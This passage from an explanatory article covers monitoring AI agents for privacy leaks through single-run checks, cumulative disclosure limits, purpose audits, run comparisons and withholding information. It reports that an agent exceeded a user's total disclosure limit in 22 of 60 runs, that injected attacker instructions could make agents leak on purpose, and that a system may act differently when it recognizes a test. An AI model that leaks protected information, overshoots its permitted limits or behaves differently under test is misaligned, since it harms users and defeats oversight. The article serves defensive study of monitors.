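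The monitors also needed instructions on what to compare. In another test, some leaks were obvious from a single run, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The nine models averaged only 60.9% on these, although a 20-line program got them all right. Adding a sentence that told the models to check whether the value was the right kind raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%.

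These experiments show what monitors can detect, but not how often agents leak in this way. Pandey and colleagues tested one frontier agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 80 scheduling runs that differed only in the hidden reason, and found no leaks. This puts the true rate on this task below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. An apparent leak in their first analysis arose because their software was counting a word that happened to appear in different phrasings. When they read the messages, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions.

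The symbolic models and tasks were small and artificial, so it is unclear how common such leaks are in real offices. An agent that has read an attacker's instructions might also leak deliberately. In either case, a monitor that checks one run at a time couldn't have confirmed that Claude was safe. The user would have had to rely on the model's good behavior, which could change with the next version.

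### Disclosures that add up

A monitor that checks one run at a time can catch another breach that no single action reveals, if it keeps a running total. Suppose the finance director lets the payroll agent answer the accounting firm's questions about up to 20 employees' salaries. Each answer does little harm by itself, but 500 of them would give the firm most of the payroll file.

Pandey and colleagues tested this problem, which they call consent composition, with an agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B. The agent worked on a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the user had limited the total. They ran the task 60 times with each of three safeguards.

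| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent disclosed too much |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Check each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Check the total disclosed against the user's limit | 0 of 60 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Checking the purpose didn't help because every disclosure served the purpose. The check on the total stopped every breach and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. A second agent, based on Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit, even without a safeguard.

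The experiment is more useful as evidence that an agent can exceed a total limit while following the rules for each step, and that checking each step more carefully may not stop it, than as evidence that a program enforcing the limit keeps the agent within it, which isn't surprising.

The count also has to cover the right period. If it restarts with each job, the payroll agent could disclose 20 salaries a day and stay within the limit every time.

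### Purpose as part of a plan

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing define an action as being for a purpose if the agent chose it as part of a plan to further that purpose, even if the plan fails.

They tested this definition by asking 187 people about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist. A rule allows sharing only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had followed the rule. When the case worker planned to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had broken it.

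An auditor can't see a plan, but can work out the best plan for the permitted purpose and compare the log with it. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) gives the example of a doctor who X-rays a patient and sends the record to a private practice that the doctor owns. Suppose the X-ray was clear enough for a diagnosis, but the doctor sent the record before making one. In the paper's model, a diagnosis is worth 12 points, and its value falls with each step. If it falls by 10% per step, an immediate diagnosis is worth 10.8 points and the delayed one 9.7. Sending the record wasn't part of the best plan for treatment, so the auditor can conclude that the doctor broke the rule limiting the record's use to treatment.

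If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record was the best choice for the patient and also earned the doctor money. The log is consistent with either motive, so the doctor has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability." They consider it practically impossible to prove from a log that someone acted only for the permitted purpose.

Unlike a monitor covered by the theorem, this audit can find a breach in a single log, because the auditor assumes that anyone pursuing the permitted purpose would have chosen the best plan. An AI agent that pursued the permitted purpose but planned badly would also fail the audit, which would be a false alarm.

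The audit also can't detect a forbidden reason that decides between two equally good plans. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, describes an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender to choose ads. One ad scores 9 points with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with both. If half the visitors are women, a network that ignores gender should show the third ad, which averages 7 while the others average 6. An auditor who sees the first ad in the log therefore has reason to suspect that the network used gender.

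Suppose the third ad comes in two versions that work equally well, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. Each choice is a best plan, so it passes the audit, but the version shown reveals the visitor's gender. The scheduling assistant can likewise leak information through its choice between slots 10 and 11 if they are equally convenient. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the auditor could detect this by comparing how the network treats women and men, which again requires looking at more than one run.

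### Accepting false alarms

A company that wants to judge each run separately can enforce a stricter rule than it needs. One of Schneider's examples prohibits a program from sending anything after it has read a file. A similar rule for the scheduling assistant would stop it from sending messages once it had read the calendar details. That would prevent the leak, but it would also block nearly every meeting proposal.

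A milder rule could require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot. The slot then depends only on which times are free, and a monitor can check it in a single run. For the accounting firm's sample, the company could require every 25th name on an alphabetical list of 500 employees. These rules would block some innocent choices, such as a later slot that the assistant picked at random, but this does little harm if the agent can try again.

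A fixed rule works less well when the user wants the agent for its judgment. For example, a user may want the assistant to find a meeting time that suits six people in three time zones. Under a rule of always taking the earliest slot, the meeting could be at a bad time for most of them.

### Comparing runs

A company that needs to leave the agent some freedom can test it by changing only the forbidden context. It could copy the calendar, replace the interview with an ordinary meeting in the copy, and run the assistant on both versions. It should do both runs in a simulation so that nobody receives two invitations.

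AI models often give different answers to the same request, so a single difference is weak evidence. If an assistant picks at random between two free slots, its choice reveals nothing about the user's reasons. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, faced the same difficulty when studying websites whose software they couldn't inspect. They proved that a site uses a piece of information if and only if that information has a causal effect on what the site shows, so researchers can test for such use with ordinary experiments and statistics.

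Suppose the company runs the assistant four times with each reason, and the assistant offers slot 10 every time for the ordinary meeting and slot 11 every time for the interview. There are 70 ways to divide the eight results into two groups of four, and only two separate the slots perfectly. If the reason made no difference, a perfect split would happen about 3% of the time. This result is fairly good evidence of a leak, but a company that ran the test on hundreds of assistants would see several such splits by chance.

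According to Xu, the number of runs needed to detect an influence grows with the inverse square of the size of its effect, so an influence half as strong takes about four times as many runs.

The company also has to decide which parts of the messages to compare. Xu tested this with replies that could leak data either in the answer or in a detail mentioned in passing. Monitors that compared only the answers caught 99.7% of the leaks in answers but 1.4% of those in passing details, and wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean replies. Monitors told to look for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing details, but wrongly flagged 75.7% of clean replies. Similarly, if the company compared only the slots that the scheduling assistant offered, it would miss an apology that the assistant added only when there was an interview.

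Comparing records of everyday work requires no extra runs, but the number of records keeps growing. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) points out that memory use and running time both grow if a monitor has to compare each new run with all the earlier ones. With 1,000 runs, there are 499,500 pairs. Few of those pairs would be useful for checking the scheduling assistant, because two weeks rarely have exactly the same free slots.

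Even a well-designed test covers only the situations someone thought to try. Xu also notes that a system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Comparing runs therefore seems better suited to regularly auditing an agent than to deciding whether it may send a particular message.

### Keeping the reason from the agent

The surest way to stop the assistant from using the reason for a busy slot is to withhold it. The calendar software could give the assistant only a list of free and busy times. Pandey and colleagues compare this to an established security technique that runs a program separately for each level of secrecy, so the run that produces public output never receives the secrets. For the accounting firm's sample, the payroll agent could choose from a list of employee numbers without seeing anyone's complaints.

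This prevents the breach without a monitor having to detect it, and a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal something it never received. But the company has to block every way the agent could get the information. An assistant with long-term memory might remember the interview from an email it handled last week, so the part that chooses the slot would need to work without that memory.

If the assistant needs the full calendar for other work, the company can do what Tschantz and colleagues suggest and make it settle on a plan before it can learn the protected information. The assistant could choose its slots from the free and busy times, and open the details only after the software has recorded its choice.

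The user loses some help this way. An assistant that doesn't know about the interview can't keep the next half hour free for the user to write up notes. A user who wants that can permit the assistant to take interviews into account, but a colleague may then be able to guess why the slot is unavailable.
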